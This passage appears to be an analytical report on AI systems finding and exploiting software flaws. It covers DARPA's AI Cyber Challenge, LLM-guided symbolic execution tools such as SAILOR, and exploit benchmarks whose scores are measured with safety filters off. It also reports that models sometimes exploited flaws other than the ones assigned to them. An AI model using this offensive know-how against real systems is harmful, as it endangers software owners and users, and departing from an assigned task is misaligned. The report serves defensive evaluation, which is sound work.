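Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026) give the fullest account in *SoK*. They had the organizers' database and all seven finalists' code. But several of them belonged to finalist teams, especially the winning one, others worked for the company that ran the contest, and ARPA-H paid for the research.

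In the final, seven systems ran for about 143 hours without human help. Each had up to $85,000 for computing and $50,000 for LLMs. The organizers had planted 63 flaws, 40 in C code and 23 in Java. About half could be anywhere in a project, and the rest lay in a recent change to the code, which narrowed the search. A patch earned three times as many points as a witness, and wrong submissions reduced a team's score.

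The seven finalists in the AI Cyber Challenge together found 54 planted flaws and patched 43, according to DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025). Reports often give these results as 77% found and 61% patched, but those percentages assume 70 planted flaws. The organizers later corrected that number to 63, which raises the joint results to 86% found and 68% patched. *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) wrongly attributes the 77% and 61% figures to "one AI system".

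The best single system found fewer, 43 of the supposed 70 flaws (61%), according to *ATLANTIS*, the winning team's own account (Kim, Han and colleagues, 2025). The joint figure for patches happens to be 43 too. The next table combines the counts of flaws found from *ATLANTIS* with the patch and spending figures from Zhang and colleagues.

| Team | Planted flaws found | Patches submitted | Share of patches correct | Spent in the final |
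|---|---|---|---|---|
| Team Atlanta | 43 | 37 | 84% | $103,300 |
| Trail of Bits | 28 | 24 | 79% | $39,600 |
| Theori | 34 | 63 | 32% | $31,800 |
| All You Need IS A Fuzzing Brain | 28 | 60 | 23% | $75,400 |
| Shellphish | 28 | 11 | 100% | $57,800 |
| 42-b3yond-6ug | 41 | 4 | 75% | $39,800 |
| Lacrosse | 1 | 3 | 33% | $7,800 |

Engineering strongly affected the ranking. 42-b3yond-6ug found almost as many flaws as the winner but lost most of its patch points because of a bug in its submission software. Lacrosse's central server ran out of memory and never recovered. Zhang and colleagues estimate that a system that reliably applied ordinary fuzzing and a simple patching agent would have finished in the top three.

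In the 2024 semifinal of DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge, competitors' systems found 22 of the planted flaws (37%) and patched 15 (25%) (DARPA, 2024). The rates rose to 86% and 68% in the final, but the two rounds used different software, budgets and scoring rules, so the increase does not measure progress in AI alone.

#### How much the systems overlapped

The seven finalists together missed nine flaws. If they had found flaws independently, the chance that all seven missed a given flaw would have been under 1%, and together they would probably have missed one or none. But they tended to find and miss the same ones. Some flaws were harder to find than others. The systems also had a lot in common, since all ran fuzzers and about 94% of their LLM spending went to Anthropic and OpenAI.

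For the 100-flaw example, this suggests that similar AI tools find many of the same flaws, which helps defenders who patch quickly. However, seven systems built for the same contest are probably more alike than an attacker's and a defender's systems would be.

#### What a flaw cost

DARPA gives an average cost of about $152 per task. According to its *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation*, a task is any single success, including a correct verdict on someone else's bug report, and total spending in the final was $359,000. Zhang and colleagues' submission counts imply about 430 correct submissions of all kinds, or roughly $830 per submission, which is hard to reconcile with the $152 average. Spending on LLMs alone was $82,000, or about $190 per submission, so DARPA's figure may leave out most of the computing.

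Cost per distinct flaw is more useful than cost per task for comparing attack with defense. The finalists spent about $6,600 for each planted flaw they found and $8,300 for each one they patched. These figures exclude two years of development and the $29.5 million in prizes. DARPA compares its average of $152 per task with bug bounties, which range from hundreds of dollars to hundreds of thousands.

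#### Patches that pass every test and are still wrong

The seven teams submitted 202 patches, not counting duplicates, and about half were correct. Two teams produced most of the wrong patches, in bursts on a few projects, but wrong patches were common elsewhere too. Zhang and colleagues gave two AI patching agents an input that triggered each planted flaw. Experts then reviewed the patches that compiled, stopped the crash and passed the project's own tests, and found that between 38% and 46% were wrong. Some hid the symptom without fixing the cause, others blocked only one route to the flaw, and a few introduced new bugs.

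Even the contest's better systems got 16% to 21% of their patches wrong, so a defender may need a person to check that the repaired program still does what its users want.

DARPA reports that patches in the contest took an average of 45 minutes to produce. In Lohn and Jackson's model, even instant patches reduced exposure only modestly, because owners still had to install them. The contest did not test installation, which is the slower step.

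#### Planted flaws and real ones

The organizers wrote most of the planted flaws by hand, modeled on old ones, so that the AI models could not have memorized them. This made the contest a fairer test, but it differed from real work in several ways. Every flaw that counted could be reached through a harness the organizers supplied, and five projects without harnesses did not count. Every flaw produced a visible failure, which excluded most logic flaws. The organizers deliberately made some flaws easy to find because they wanted to test patching.

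The systems also found real flaws that nobody had planted. DARPA first counted 18, with patches for 11. CyberScoop noted that all 11 patches were for Java projects, leaving the six flaws in C code unpatched. Zhang and colleagues later counted 25 real flaws in ten projects, 12 of them patched. These finds are stronger evidence than the planted flaws that the tools work on real software, but the success rate on real flaws cannot be calculated because nobody knows how many the systems missed.

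### How far the finalists relied on symbolic execution

Mayhem won DARPA's 2016 Cyber Grand Challenge with symbolic execution. In the 2025 AI Cyber Challenge final, only Team Atlanta used the technique, in its concolic form, which starts from a real run of the program. Kim and colleagues credit it with 2 of their system's 118 verified findings, or 1.7%. The ordinary fuzzer that came with each project produced 58, and the starting inputs that came with it produced another 9.

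The 1.7% figure probably understates the value of concolic execution. Kim and colleagues credit each finding to the component that produced the final input, but they observed that components often built on each other's progress. If concolic execution reached a new part of the code and the fuzzer then found a flaw there, the finding was credited to the fuzzer. Their logs are also incomplete.

Other teams did without concolic execution partly because of the work it requires. When Team Atlanta tried an existing concolic tool on 411 open-source projects, 161 failed to build. After repairs, 409 worked. Before the contest, the team also used an LLM to write models of external functions that the tool could not analyze.

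Fuzzing found many of the flaws, at least in C. In a laboratory experiment, Zhang and colleagues ran plain fuzzing on every planted flaw and found 30 of the 40 in C but only 4 of the 23 in Java. The finalists found 22 flaws that this experiment missed, and Zhang and colleagues attribute most of that gain to LLMs.

Several of those 22 were behind conditions that random inputs almost never satisfy, such as a particular text pattern or compressed data. Symbolic execution is the classic way to find inputs that do, but here LLMs found them by reading the code. They failed when an input had to remain valid through several encryption steps, because small errors added up. Zhang and colleagues suggest that conventional tools could help with those cases. LLMs have improved greatly since the contest, so its 2025 results underestimate what such a system could do now.

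### What happened to the contest's software

All the finalists had to publish their systems, and four did so on the day of the results. The Record's *AI Cyber Challenge winners at DEF CON 2025* describes a further $1.4 million for teams that could show they had used their technology in critical infrastructure.

Zhang and colleagues are cautious about wider use because the systems ran on large cloud clusters and cost hundreds of dollars per project, while most open-source maintainers need something that runs cheaply on one machine. A group at Georgia Tech, where many of Team Atlanta's members work, has begun adapting the systems for ordinary projects.

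Publication helps attackers as well. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that someone could adapt the designs to generate exploits, but argue that the benefits outweigh this risk because the systems repair flaws as well as find them. Attackers do not need the repair capability, however, so the argument depends on maintainers running the tools before attackers do, and maintainers face greater obstacles to using them.

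### Later programs on proofs and exploitability

Since HACMS, DARPA has concentrated on making proofs cheaper to maintain. In a report on a $6 million contract for BAE Systems, Defense and Munitions explains that any change to the code or specification can force engineers to redo the proof, so the expense continues.

PEARLS, a small program that is now complete, looked for ways to repair proofs with machine learning. DARPA's stated goal was for a moderate change to the code to need only a moderate, automatic change to the proof. Galois, one of the contractors, reported that its own tool succeeded on 94% of the proofs it tested, though a person still had to write the first proof. LLMs have since become much better at writing first proofs too.

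PEARLS led to a larger program, PROVERS, which DARPA (2023) launched to bring proof tools to software engineers with no training in formal methods. In one early result, hosted on seL4's website, a PROVERS team ran existing, unmodified mission software for a group of drones on the verified seL4 kernel. The drones completed a simulated surveillance mission on real hardware. The mission software remained unverified and ran in a Linux partition, following the HACMS approach of containing code that has not been proved correct.

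Defense programs now focus more on getting formal methods adopted. DARPA's Resilient Software Systems Capstone works with each military service to promote them, according to MeriTalk. Slides from HCSS (2026), a conference on high-confidence software, propose that government projects start with light methods and add rigor in steps, as need and budget allow. They also raise the question of how to make the technology clear to developers and decision-makers, "not just to PhDs". The Pentagon evidently still finds formal methods hard to use, even after HACMS and as proofs become easier to produce.

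Two other DARPA programs deal directly with software flaws. CHESS (Computers and Humans Exploring Software Security) set out to combine people and automated tools to find vulnerabilities. INGOTS (Intelligent Generation of Tools for Security) aims to identify severe flaws that attackers could chain together in software such as browsers and phone operating systems, and to fix those flaws first. Deciding which flaws to repair first requires judging how exploitable they are, which attackers must also do when choosing targets.

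### Sponsors' reports and secret work

DARPA and the teams it funded produced nearly all of this record and had reasons to present it favorably, and programs that disappoint rarely become case studies. The AI Cyber Challenge is the easiest to check because Zhang and colleagues could compare the headline results with the organizers' data, and DARPA published the correction from 70 flaws to 63. For HACMS, outsiders have mostly summaries, which don't show how skilled the red team was or which attacks it tried.

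The public record is incomplete because the agencies with the strongest reasons to automate exploit writing, those that break into foreign systems, don't publish their results. Among the programs described here, only the 2016 Cyber Grand Challenge publicly scored machines on attacking each other. The later programs have defensive aims, and their publications don't show how much money or skill governments put into offensive versions of the same tools.

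## Experiments with symbolic execution and language models

Symbolic execution played only a small part in the AI Cyber Challenge, partly because it takes a lot of preparation. Several research groups have now used LLMs to do much of that preparation. Their experiments show where symbolic execution still helps a strong model, and give some idea of how useful the combination would be to an attacker.

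### History: KLEE and the first automatic exploits

James King described symbolic execution in 1976, but it only became useful on real programs in the 2000s, which Luo and colleagues credit to the arrival of practical constraint solvers. In 2008 Cristian Cadar, Daniel Dunbar and Dawson Engler presented KLEE, the engine that much later research builds on or competes with. On 89 small Unix utilities, KLEE's tests covered over 90% of the code on average, more than the developers' handwritten tests. Across 452 programs averaging under 1,000 lines each, it found 56 serious bugs, including three that had been in the utilities for more than 15 years.

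A solver that can find an input that overflows a buffer can also search for one that achieves an attacker's goal, if a researcher adds that goal to the conditions. In 2008, Brumley, Poosankam and colleagues took a step towards this by comparing five Microsoft programs with their patched versions and solving for inputs that failed the check the patch had added. Such an input probably triggers the flaw in the old version, but may only crash it. In 2011, Avgerinos, Cha and colleagues automated the whole process from source code to an exploit that took control of the program. Their system produced 16 of these exploits from 14 open-source projects, two of them for previously unreported flaws.

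The 2011 exploits relied on two classic kinds of memory flaw and did not have to defeat defenses that randomize memory layout or restrict where a program can jump. Brumley's group later built Mayhem, which won DARPA's 2016 contest, but large programs remained difficult. Besides the doubling of paths, an engine had no method for choosing where in a million lines of code to begin. An expert had to choose a starting point, write a harness for it and model everything the code depended on.

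### SAILOR: an LLM writes the harnesses

*Guiding Symbolic Execution with Static Analysis and LLMs for Vulnerability Discovery* (Shafiuzzaman, Desai and colleagues, 2026) describes SAILOR, a system that automates the expert's part. A static analyzer first flags lines that resemble known kinds of memory error. For each flagged line, OpenAI's GPT-5 writes a harness to direct KLEE there, and revises it if it does not compile or KLEE does not reach the line. When KLEE finds values that cause a memory error, SAILOR runs the project's unmodified code on them and counts a flaw only if that code fails too.

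The team ran SAILOR on ten open-source projects totaling 6.8 million lines of code. The static analyzer produced 87,385 warnings. KLEE triggered a memory error for 1,345 of them, and 421 of those also crashed the unmodified code. After merging crashes at the same line, the team had 379 previously unknown flaws. It also ran five other approaches, and SAILOR without the static analyzer, on the same projects.

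| Approach | Flaws reported | Flaws confirmed |
|---|---|---|
| KLEE with harnesses written by people | 19 | 0 |
| KLEE with harnesses an LLM wrote in one attempt | 86 | 0 |
| LLM reading one file at a time | 1,781 | 5 |
| LLM reviewing the static analyzer's warnings | 1,363 | 2 |
| General coding agent | 430 | 12 |
| SAILOR without the static analyzer | 276 | 31 |
| SAILOR | 1,345 | 379 |

The coding agent was Claude Code running Claude Opus 4.6, with access to all the code and no limit on its turns. Only a quarter of the inputs it proposed to trigger crashes did so, and about half of those crashes were duplicates.

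Symbolic execution does not account for all of the gap between 379 and 12. SAILOR worked through the warnings in separate sessions and used about 2.3 billion tokens, the word fragments that LLMs read and write. Shafiuzzaman and colleagues do not say how many the agent used, and an agent with no list of places to look may stop early. Twelve also seems low for Opus 4.6, which Anthropic says found serious flaws without special tooling. *Partnering with Mozilla to improve Firefox's security* (Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) mentions more than 500 previously unknown flaws that Claude found in well-tested open-source software.

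The team concludes from tests with each component missing that every part of SAILOR is necessary, but some of these comparisons changed more than one thing. The approach used to test "no feedback", in which an LLM wrote each harness in one attempt, also lacked the static analyzer's warnings. Without the static analyzer, confirmed flaws fell from 379 to 31. None of the 31 was among the 379, and on one project this version found 20 flaws while the full system found 11. The static analyzer therefore affected where SAILOR looked as well as how many flaws it found.

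SAILOR found nothing in three of the ten projects (curl, OpenSSL and SQLite), which used 37% of the tokens. Their internal functions need elaborate setup before they work, and the LLM could not reproduce it. For OpenSSL, no harness compiled. The team's 99.6% false alarm rate for the static analyzer counts every unconfirmed warning as false, including thousands about OpenSSL that KLEE never tested. The coding agent confirmed five flaws in OpenSSL.

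The number of attempts is also uncertain. Shafiuzzaman and colleagues say they filtered the largest project's 19,140 warnings down to 1,260 before the LLM started work, but their totals include all 19,140. If the LLM worked on only 1,260, about one attempt in 24 produced a distinct flaw, rather than one in 368.

SAILOR used about 6 million tokens per distinct flaw. At GPT-5's launch prices, that is between $8 and $60, depending on the mix of input and output tokens. The finalists in the AI Cyber Challenge spent about $6,600 per planted flaw. The figures are not really comparable, since the contest counted only flaws reachable through the organizers' harnesses, while SAILOR wrote its own.

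On one project the team replaced GPT-5 with DeepSeek-V3.2, a Chinese model that anyone can download. KLEE then reported 490 errors instead of 71, but the number of confirmed flaws fell only from 14 to 12. Evidence from a single project is thin, but it suggests that mechanical checks can make up for a weaker model. This affects who can use such a system, because a downloadable model has no provider watching for misuse.

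### Other ways to divide the work

Luo and colleagues built ConcoLLMic, a prototype concolic engine in which LLM agents do most of the work. On a small program that loops 84 times, a conventional engine turns the loop into hundreds of clauses, while the agent reduces it to one sentence about how close together two numbers must be. The team tested ConcoLLMic on 12 real programs, four of which mix programming languages, something conventional engines do not support. It covered 115% to 233% more code than conventional engines and 81% more than AFL++, a widely used fuzzer, and it found 11 new vulnerabilities.

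Symbolon (Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses an LLM agent to rewrite a program into a version that is easier for KLEE to analyze, for example by giving a loop a fixed number of iterations. It leaves KLEE itself unchanged and runs the resulting tests on the original program. The agent learns useful kinds of rewriting on small programs, where experiments take little compute. Across 32 real programs, KLEE covered 3.69 times as many lines on average with Symbolon, used about 1/29 of the memory and needed less than 1/100 of the solver time per query. The gains vary a lot, and coverage rose by a third in the paper's worked example. Zhu and colleagues also added Symbolon to an existing symbolic tool for the Linux kernel and found 21 previously unknown bugs, but they do not say how many an attacker could exploit.

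BugLens, which Li, Zhang and colleagues presented in 2025, uses an LLM to sort static analysis warnings about the Linux kernel. The LLM follows fixed steps to judge whether the flagged code could matter for security and whether the conditions for the bug can occur. This raised precision, the share of reported flaws that are real, from 0.10 to 0.72. In SAILOR's experiment, an LLM that reviewed warnings got 2 out of 1,363 right, but the test was very different. That LLM had to supply an input that crashed the real code, and it received all the warnings for a file at once. Precision also doesn't measure how many real flaws a filter discards, which matters more to a defender than to an attacker.

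ConcoLLMic comes closest to using a language model in place of a solver, although its agents can still call one. The substitution works for finding flaws but not for proving that none exist. If a solver shows that no length overflows the corrected buffer, the buffer is safe, but if an LLM finds no such length, one may still exist. Symbolon and SAILOR also give up proof. Symbolon's rewritten programs may behave differently from the originals, and SAILOR's harnesses cut away code and shorten loops, so finding no flaw in them is little evidence that the real program is safe. All three systems make it easier to find a witness but don't help show that none exists, which was the one use of a solver that only defenders had.

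### When reading the code worked best

In December 2026 Anthropic compared four methods of using LLMs to find logic bugs, which make a program break one of its own rules without crashing. The simplest method worked best. *Anthropic's AI bug tests uncover previously undisclosed flaws* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that the researchers chose 21 bugs that had become public between 2016 and 2026 in four open-source projects, including the database SQLite. They gave Claude Mythos 5 the code from before each fix. The model had three runs per bug and could submit up to 1,000 inputs per run. It scored when an input made the old and fixed versions behave differently.

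In half of the trials the researchers also told the model which rule the program broke.

| Method | Bugs found without the rule | Bugs found with the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Code review by an agent | 11 | 20 |
| Informal correctness proof | 8 | 21 |
| Symbolic execution directed by the LLM | 0 | 13 |
| Fuzzing with checks from the LLM | 0 | 1 |

In an informal correctness proof, the model argues in ordinary language, without a proof checker, that the code always follows its rules, and looks for a bug where the argument fails. The count of 13 bugs for symbolic execution is misleading. Antipov (2026), in *Linux, к твоему контролёру есть вопросы*, a Russian news report, credits the method with all 13, but according to Pogorelec, the model found them while reading the code, and the symbolic execution engine confirmed only two.

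With only 21 bugs, the difference between 11 and 8 could easily be chance, but 11 to 0 is too large a gap for that. The researchers assumed that a successful input meant the model had understood the bug. Some of the 1,000 inputs per run could have succeeded by luck, but fuzzing failed almost completely, which suggests this was rare.

Knowing the rule mattered more than the choice between the two best methods. It nearly doubled the score for code review and more than doubled it for informal proofs. Finding logic bugs therefore depends on a specification, as formal verification does. This ought to give maintainers, who know what they meant their code to do, an advantage over outsiders, who have to infer it. But the experiment overstates that advantage, because the researchers supplied exactly the rule that the program broke. A maintainer would have to check hundreds of rules without knowing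 which ones the code broke.

Models are also getting better at inferring the rules. When reviewing code without being given the rule, Claude Sonnet 4.5 found one of the 21 bugs, Opus 4.5 found five, Mythos 5 found 11 and Mythos 5.2 found 15. Antipov notes that newer models remember some of the old bugs, which accounts for part of the rise. But memory can't explain all of Anthropic's results, because the models also found 316 other bugs in the old versions of the projects, and 127 of them were neither fixed nor already known.

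The methods also worked on current software. Informal proofs exposed more than a hundred errors in the Linux kernel's eBPF verifier, which checks small programs before the kernel runs them. At least one let a local user gain extra privileges. The verifier is itself a static analyzer, and the rest of the system relies on it for protection. Antipov says the kernel developers have all the reports and have been releasing fixes for months.

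Google's comparison of an LLM system and a conventional tool had a much closer result. *Fuzzers vs. AI* (Groß, 2026) compares reports from two Google systems on V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine, from April to September 2026. Fuzzilli is a fuzzer that Google designed for JavaScript engines, and BigSleep is an LLM system that reviews each day's code changes. BigSleep filed 441 reports to Fuzzilli's 316. Among reports that Google classed as vulnerabilities, Fuzzilli led 178 to 95. After Groß removed duplicates and reports that led to no fix, BigSleep was ahead again, 45 to 37.

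Only about a quarter of the flaws in the bug tracker were found by both the fuzzer and the LLM. That probably understates the true overlap, because once a flaw reported by one system is fixed, the other can't find it. In separate experiments on flaws reported since 2023, Groß estimated the overlap at roughly 60%. Even at that level, someone who ran only a fuzzer or only an LLM would miss many flaws that a rival running the other could find.

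### What formal tools add to a strong model

The apparent contradiction between SAILOR's results and Anthropic's comes from the different flaws they concern. SAILOR looked for memory errors, for which the rule is the same in every program and KLEE can detect a violation by itself. Anthropic looked for violations of rules that developers had never written down. A symbolic engine cannot check such a rule until someone writes it down, and by then the model has done most of the work of finding the flaw. V8 falls somewhere in between, because its fuzzer is the product of years of specialized work and usually reveals a flaw by causing a crash.

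Tools can also confirm the flaws that LLMs report. Without confirmation, LLMs in SAILOR's experiment produced hundreds of false reports for each real flaw. Anthropic's researchers confirmed flaws without a symbolic engine by running each input on the vulnerable and fixed versions of the program. This takes little effort when a fixed version exists, but anyone looking for unknown bugs has no fixed version and needs another test.

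Solvers and LLMs also fail on different inputs. Solvers are good at exact conditions, such as several fields that must hold particular values at once, while LLMs are better at inputs that have to make sense as a whole. Shafiuzzaman and colleagues examined 15 flaws that SAILOR missed and an LLM working alone found. The static analyzer missed four of them. It flagged the right place for the other 11, but KLEE could not produce values that crashed the real program, often because the program first had to be in a valid state.

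Formal tools still have a clear advantage when the goal is to establish that no flaw remains. Trying to prove that code is safe can also expose bugs. Anthropic reports that Claude found bugs that had gone undetected for years while writing proofs for 123 open-source libraries. A model reviewing code can overlook a difficult case, but a proof checker rejects a proof that omits one.

How much symbolic execution adds to the strongest current models is unknown. SAILOR used GPT-5, from 2025, and its strongest rival was an agent running Opus 4.6. Neither experiment compared a SAILOR-like system with plain code review by a model like Mythos 5.2 on the same memory errors. Plain review's score rose from 1 to 15 out of 21 between Sonnet 4.5 and Mythos 5.2, so such a test could well show a smaller gap than 379 to 12.

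### What an attacker would gain

Some of the 379 flaws SAILOR found may not be exploitable. Its harnesses call functions deep inside a program and fill in the surrounding data themselves. In the real program, other code prepares that data and may never produce the values that cause the crash, in which case the flaw is a bug but not a vulnerability. Running the unmodified code shows that a function can fail, but doesn't establish whether an outsider can trigger the failure.

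The team tried to reproduce the 421 crashes with a fuzzer and succeeded for 251. The fuzzer started from the values KLEE had already found, so this is a fairly weak test of whether an ordinary file or message could cause the crash. The other 170 needed a precise combination of internal values that the fuzzer was unlikely to hit, though some may still be reachable by a route nobody tried. The number an attacker could use is therefore unknown and could be far below 379.

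An attacker still has to turn a reachable crash into an exploit. About two thirds of SAILOR's crashes involved reading or writing outside a block of memory that the program had requested, which sometimes gives an attacker control but often does not. Shafiuzzaman and colleagues did not try to find out which of their crashes would. The 2011 system did take this step, but only for simple flaws on systems without modern defenses. An unreleased model produced the attack chains that Anthropic reported in October 2026, and an attacker with a model like that would find a list of candidate crashes more useful than the SAILOR experiment alone suggests.

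SAILOR, ConcoLLMic and Symbolon all work on source code, so keeping that code private gives software owners some protection. Open-source projects, on which the researchers ran nearly all of these tests, do not have this protection. It is also unreliable for private software, since one of Anthropic's attack chains was against Windows, whose source code Microsoft does not publish.

SAILOR's output also helps maintainers, who get the line that failed and the values for testing a repair. Shafiuzzaman and colleagues published the system but are withholding the crash files until maintainers have dealt with the reports. However, anyone can run the published system on other projects, whose maintainers would get no warning.

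An attacker with a long list of crashes can discard those that look difficult and keep the one or two that seem promising. A maintainer has to go through all of them, including those that no outsider could reach, and Anthropic had already identified this work as the bottleneck. Confirming crashes by running the real code therefore saves a maintainer more work than it saves an attacker, but the maintainer still has to find out whether each confirmed crash matters.

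Maintainers gain most by searching for vulnerabilities before their users are exposed. Fuzzilli usually starts testing a change to V8 within hours, and BigSleep reviews changes once a day. Volunteers who maintain a small library rarely have such systems, and their code may have gone years without a similar search.

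## Tests of AI models' ability to write exploits

SAILOR's experiment went as far as producing crashes. Other researchers have built benchmarks (fixed sets of tasks with a common scoring rule) to measure how often AI models can turn a flaw into an exploit.

Tests of exploit writing usually start with real flaws that maintainers have already fixed. Researchers rebuild the flawed version of each program inside a container, an isolated environment that behaves the same way on every run. The model works there as an agent, so it can read source code, run commands, test an idea and try again. Researchers give it some information about the flaw and limit its time, money or steps. A checking program, sometimes helped by another AI model, then decides whether the model succeeded.

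AI companies usually switch off their safety filters for these tests, so the scores measure what a model can do, which may be more than the public can get it to do. When *ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) restored OpenAI's default filters for GPT-5.5, the filters blocked every attempt to write an exploit.

### Three definitions of success

CyberGym, ExploitBench and ExploitGym differ most in what they count as success. In the earlier example, a program accepts messages of up to 80 bytes into a 64-byte buffer. CyberGym would give a model the code and a description of the flaw, and the model would succeed by producing a message that crashes the program. ExploitGym would give the model such a message and require it to turn the message into an exploit that runs code of the model's choosing. ExploitBench would give the model the correction from 80 to 64 and score it on how far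 it got between running the faulty check and taking control. An attacker who studies a published patch is in a similar position to a model in ExploitBench.

Lee and Brumley (2026), in *ExploitBench*, compare the three designs.

| | CyberGym | ExploitBench | ExploitGym |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flaws | 1,507 in 188 projects | 41 in V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine | 898 (520 in ordinary programs, 185 in V8, 193 in the Linux kernel) |
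| Success | A crash | Up to 16 separate steps | Running unauthorized code through the given flaw |
| Who decides | A program | A program | A program, then an AI judge |
| Limit | About 100 steps and $2 | 300 steps, best of three runs | Two hours, one run |
| Protections | Not relevant to a crash | On | Off, then on for the cases solved |

A high score on CyberGym is weak evidence that a model can do the harder step of gaining full control of a target. Lee and Brumley report that the best early score was 20%. By September 2026, *Feyospace-v1* (2026) reported that further training had raised the scores of three open-weight models, which anyone can download, to between 50% and 63%. The training also improved their results on ExploitBench and ExploitGym, but the models still did not gain full control of their targets.

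Lee and Brumley criticize tests that stop at a crash, because a fuzzer can produce one. They also object that ExploitGym's main results come from programs with their protections turned off, that its pass-or-fail score hides partial progress, and that its AI judge may not give the same verdict twice. Another objection is that its two-hour limit favors models whose provider responds quickly. Some models took about eight times as many steps as others in that time.

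Wang and colleagues' paper appeared four days before Lee and Brumley's and already deals with part of this. It includes runs with the protections on and compares the AI judges with human experts on 58 runs. A judge based on GPT-5.5 agreed with the experts on all 58, and one based on Claude agreed on 56. Wang and colleagues accept that their score misses partial progress. Lee and Brumley say that ExploitGym's test is better for counting how many flaws lead to any unauthorized code execution.

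In both of its errors in the audit, the Claude judge credited a model with using the intended flaw when the model had used another. That was the only judge to score the runs of Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic carried out itself. At the audit's error rate, Mythos Preview's total would be about five too high. Mythos Preview also had an extra file of instructions, although Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) write in *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits*, an Anthropic post about the results, that every model had identical prompts.

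### Results in spring 2026

Both exploit benchmarks appeared in May 2026. ExploitBench shows more clearly where models stopped. For five of the nine models tested, the table shows the number of flaws, out of 41, on which each model reached each stage.

| Stage | Mythos Preview | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Claude Opus 4.7 | Claude Haiku 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ran the flawed code | 41 | 41 | 40 | 41 | 40 |
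| Triggered the flaw | 37 | 27 | 23 | 24 | 5 |
| Gained some control inside V8's sandbox | 35 | 13 | 16 | 12 | 0 |
| Gained some control outside the sandbox | 21 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Ran its own code | 18 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The sandbox isolates the memory that holds a web page's own data, to limit the damage from a flaw in V8. Almost no publicly available model got past it. GPT-5.5 reached the highest level for one flaw, but only when it ran inside OpenAI's own agent software. Lee and Brumley doubted that longer runs would have helped the others, because many quit or stalled before using all their steps.

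Mythos Preview cost about $204 per run, with three runs on each flaw. The total for all runs works out to roughly $1,400 for each of the 18 flaws it fully exploited. In one case it carried out a plan that Lee and another expert had discussed and dismissed as too complex.

On ExploitGym, Mythos Preview solved 157 of the 898 cases (17.5%) and GPT-5.5 solved 120 (13.4%). The highest achievable score is unknown because some of the flaws may be impossible to exploit and the researchers do not have a working exploit for every case.

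Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, the two leading models, solved 91 of the same cases. A maintainer who used only GPT-5.5 to decide which flaws were dangerous would have missed 66 that Mythos Preview could exploit, and one who used only Mythos Preview would have missed 29 that GPT-5.5 could exploit. One model's failure to exploit a flaw is therefore weak evidence that the flaw is harmless.

The models also often gained control through flaws the researchers had not given them. Counting those cases raises Mythos Preview's total to 226 and GPT-5.5's to 210, which nearly closes the gap between them. Usually a model found a more useful flaw near the assigned one. In a few runs it judged the assigned flaw useless and searched the program for another. Some of the flaws the models found may have been in their training data, since the programs were old versions with publicly documented flaws.

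### What the protections did

Most modern systems have protections that make flaws harder to exploit without removing them. Address randomization shuffles the layout of memory to hide the addresses of the code and data that an exploit needs. A stack canary is a secret value that the program checks for signs of tampering. The V8 JavaScript engine has a sandbox, and Linux can limit which kernel features an ordinary program may access.

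Wang and colleagues first ran every case with these protections off, then turned them on and reran the cases that each model had solved.

| Model | Solved, protections off | Solved, protections on | Share that survived |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 157 (17.5%) | 45 (5.0%) | 29% |
| GPT-5.5 | 120 (13.4%) | 21 (2.3%) | 18% |
| GPT-5.4 | 54 (6.0%) | 3 (0.3%) | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 15 (1.7%) | 0 | 0% |
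| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 12 (1.3%) | 0 | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 7 (0.8%) | 0 | 0% |
| GLM-5.1 | 4 (0.4%) | 0 | 0% |

The protections stopped 81% of the successes across all seven models but helped least against the strongest ones. They stopped every success by the four weakest models, but less than three-quarters of Mythos Preview's. If that pattern continues, the same protections will stop a smaller share of attacks by later models.

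The effect of the protections also varied with the target. With them on, Mythos Preview kept 25 of its 107 successes against ordinary programs, 17 of 38 against V8 and 3 of 12 against the Linux kernel. GPT-5.5 kept 3 of 27 against V8 and 8 of 22 against the kernel. These counts are too small to show which protection is strongest.

In the second round, Wang and colleagues did not rerun the cases that a model had failed with the protections off. A model might have solved a few of those on a second attempt, so the totals with protections are probably somewhat low. But some of the drop may also be due to chance, because a model that solves a case once can fail the next time even if nothing has changed. In a separate six-hour experiment with protections off, Mythos Preview had solved 127 cases at the two-hour mark, compared with 157 in the main run. That difference is much smaller than the fall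 from 157 to 45 with the protections on, so the protections must account for most of the fall.

An attacker who needs only one success would still find the lower rate useful. Suppose an attacker has a list of flaws like those in ExploitGym and a model as capable as Mythos Preview. At a success rate of 17.5%, four flaws give the attacker a better than even chance of at least one exploit. At 5%, it takes 14. The protections therefore make the attacker find or buy more than three times as many flaws for the same chance, which is a large gain for a defender who only has to turn them on once. Protections also work against flaws that nobody has reported, which patches don't, but they only make exploitation harder and, unlike a proof, don't rule it out.

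With protections on, Mythos Preview exploited 18 of the 41 V8 flaws in ExploitBench (44%) but only 17 of the 185 in ExploitGym (9%). Differences in design could explain the gap. ExploitBench supplies the patch, counts the best of three runs, and uses flaws for which Google offers a $10,000 reward for a working exploit. Many of ExploitGym's V8 flaws came from automatic crash reports, and such flaws are less likely to be exploitable. The 44% is therefore closer to the risk from a serious flaw with a public patch, and the 9% to the risk from an average crash.

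Even ExploitBench's top stage is less than a full attack on a browser. Cheng and colleagues compare it to taking control of one tab. An intruder would still have to get past the browser's outer defenses to reach the rest of the computer.

### Scores since the spring

Models improved quickly over the summer. OpenAI's September 2026 announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, lists ExploitGym scores for several newer models. The table also includes Mythos Preview's earlier results.

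| Model | ExploitGym score | Time limit |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 17.5% | Two hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 22.7% | Six hours |
| Claude Opus 5 | 22.0% | Not stated |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 28.4% | Not stated |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 30.3% | None |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 30.4% | Not stated |
| GPT-6 Astra | 42.4% | None |

GPT-6 Astra's score corresponds to about 380 cases. All the spring models together solved 239, counting the six-hour runs. OpenAI says removing the time limit made little difference because its models are fast, but it does not say whether the protections were on. If OpenAI followed ExploitGym's main setting, the protections were off, and the comparable Mythos Preview score is 17.5% or 22.7%, not 5.0%.

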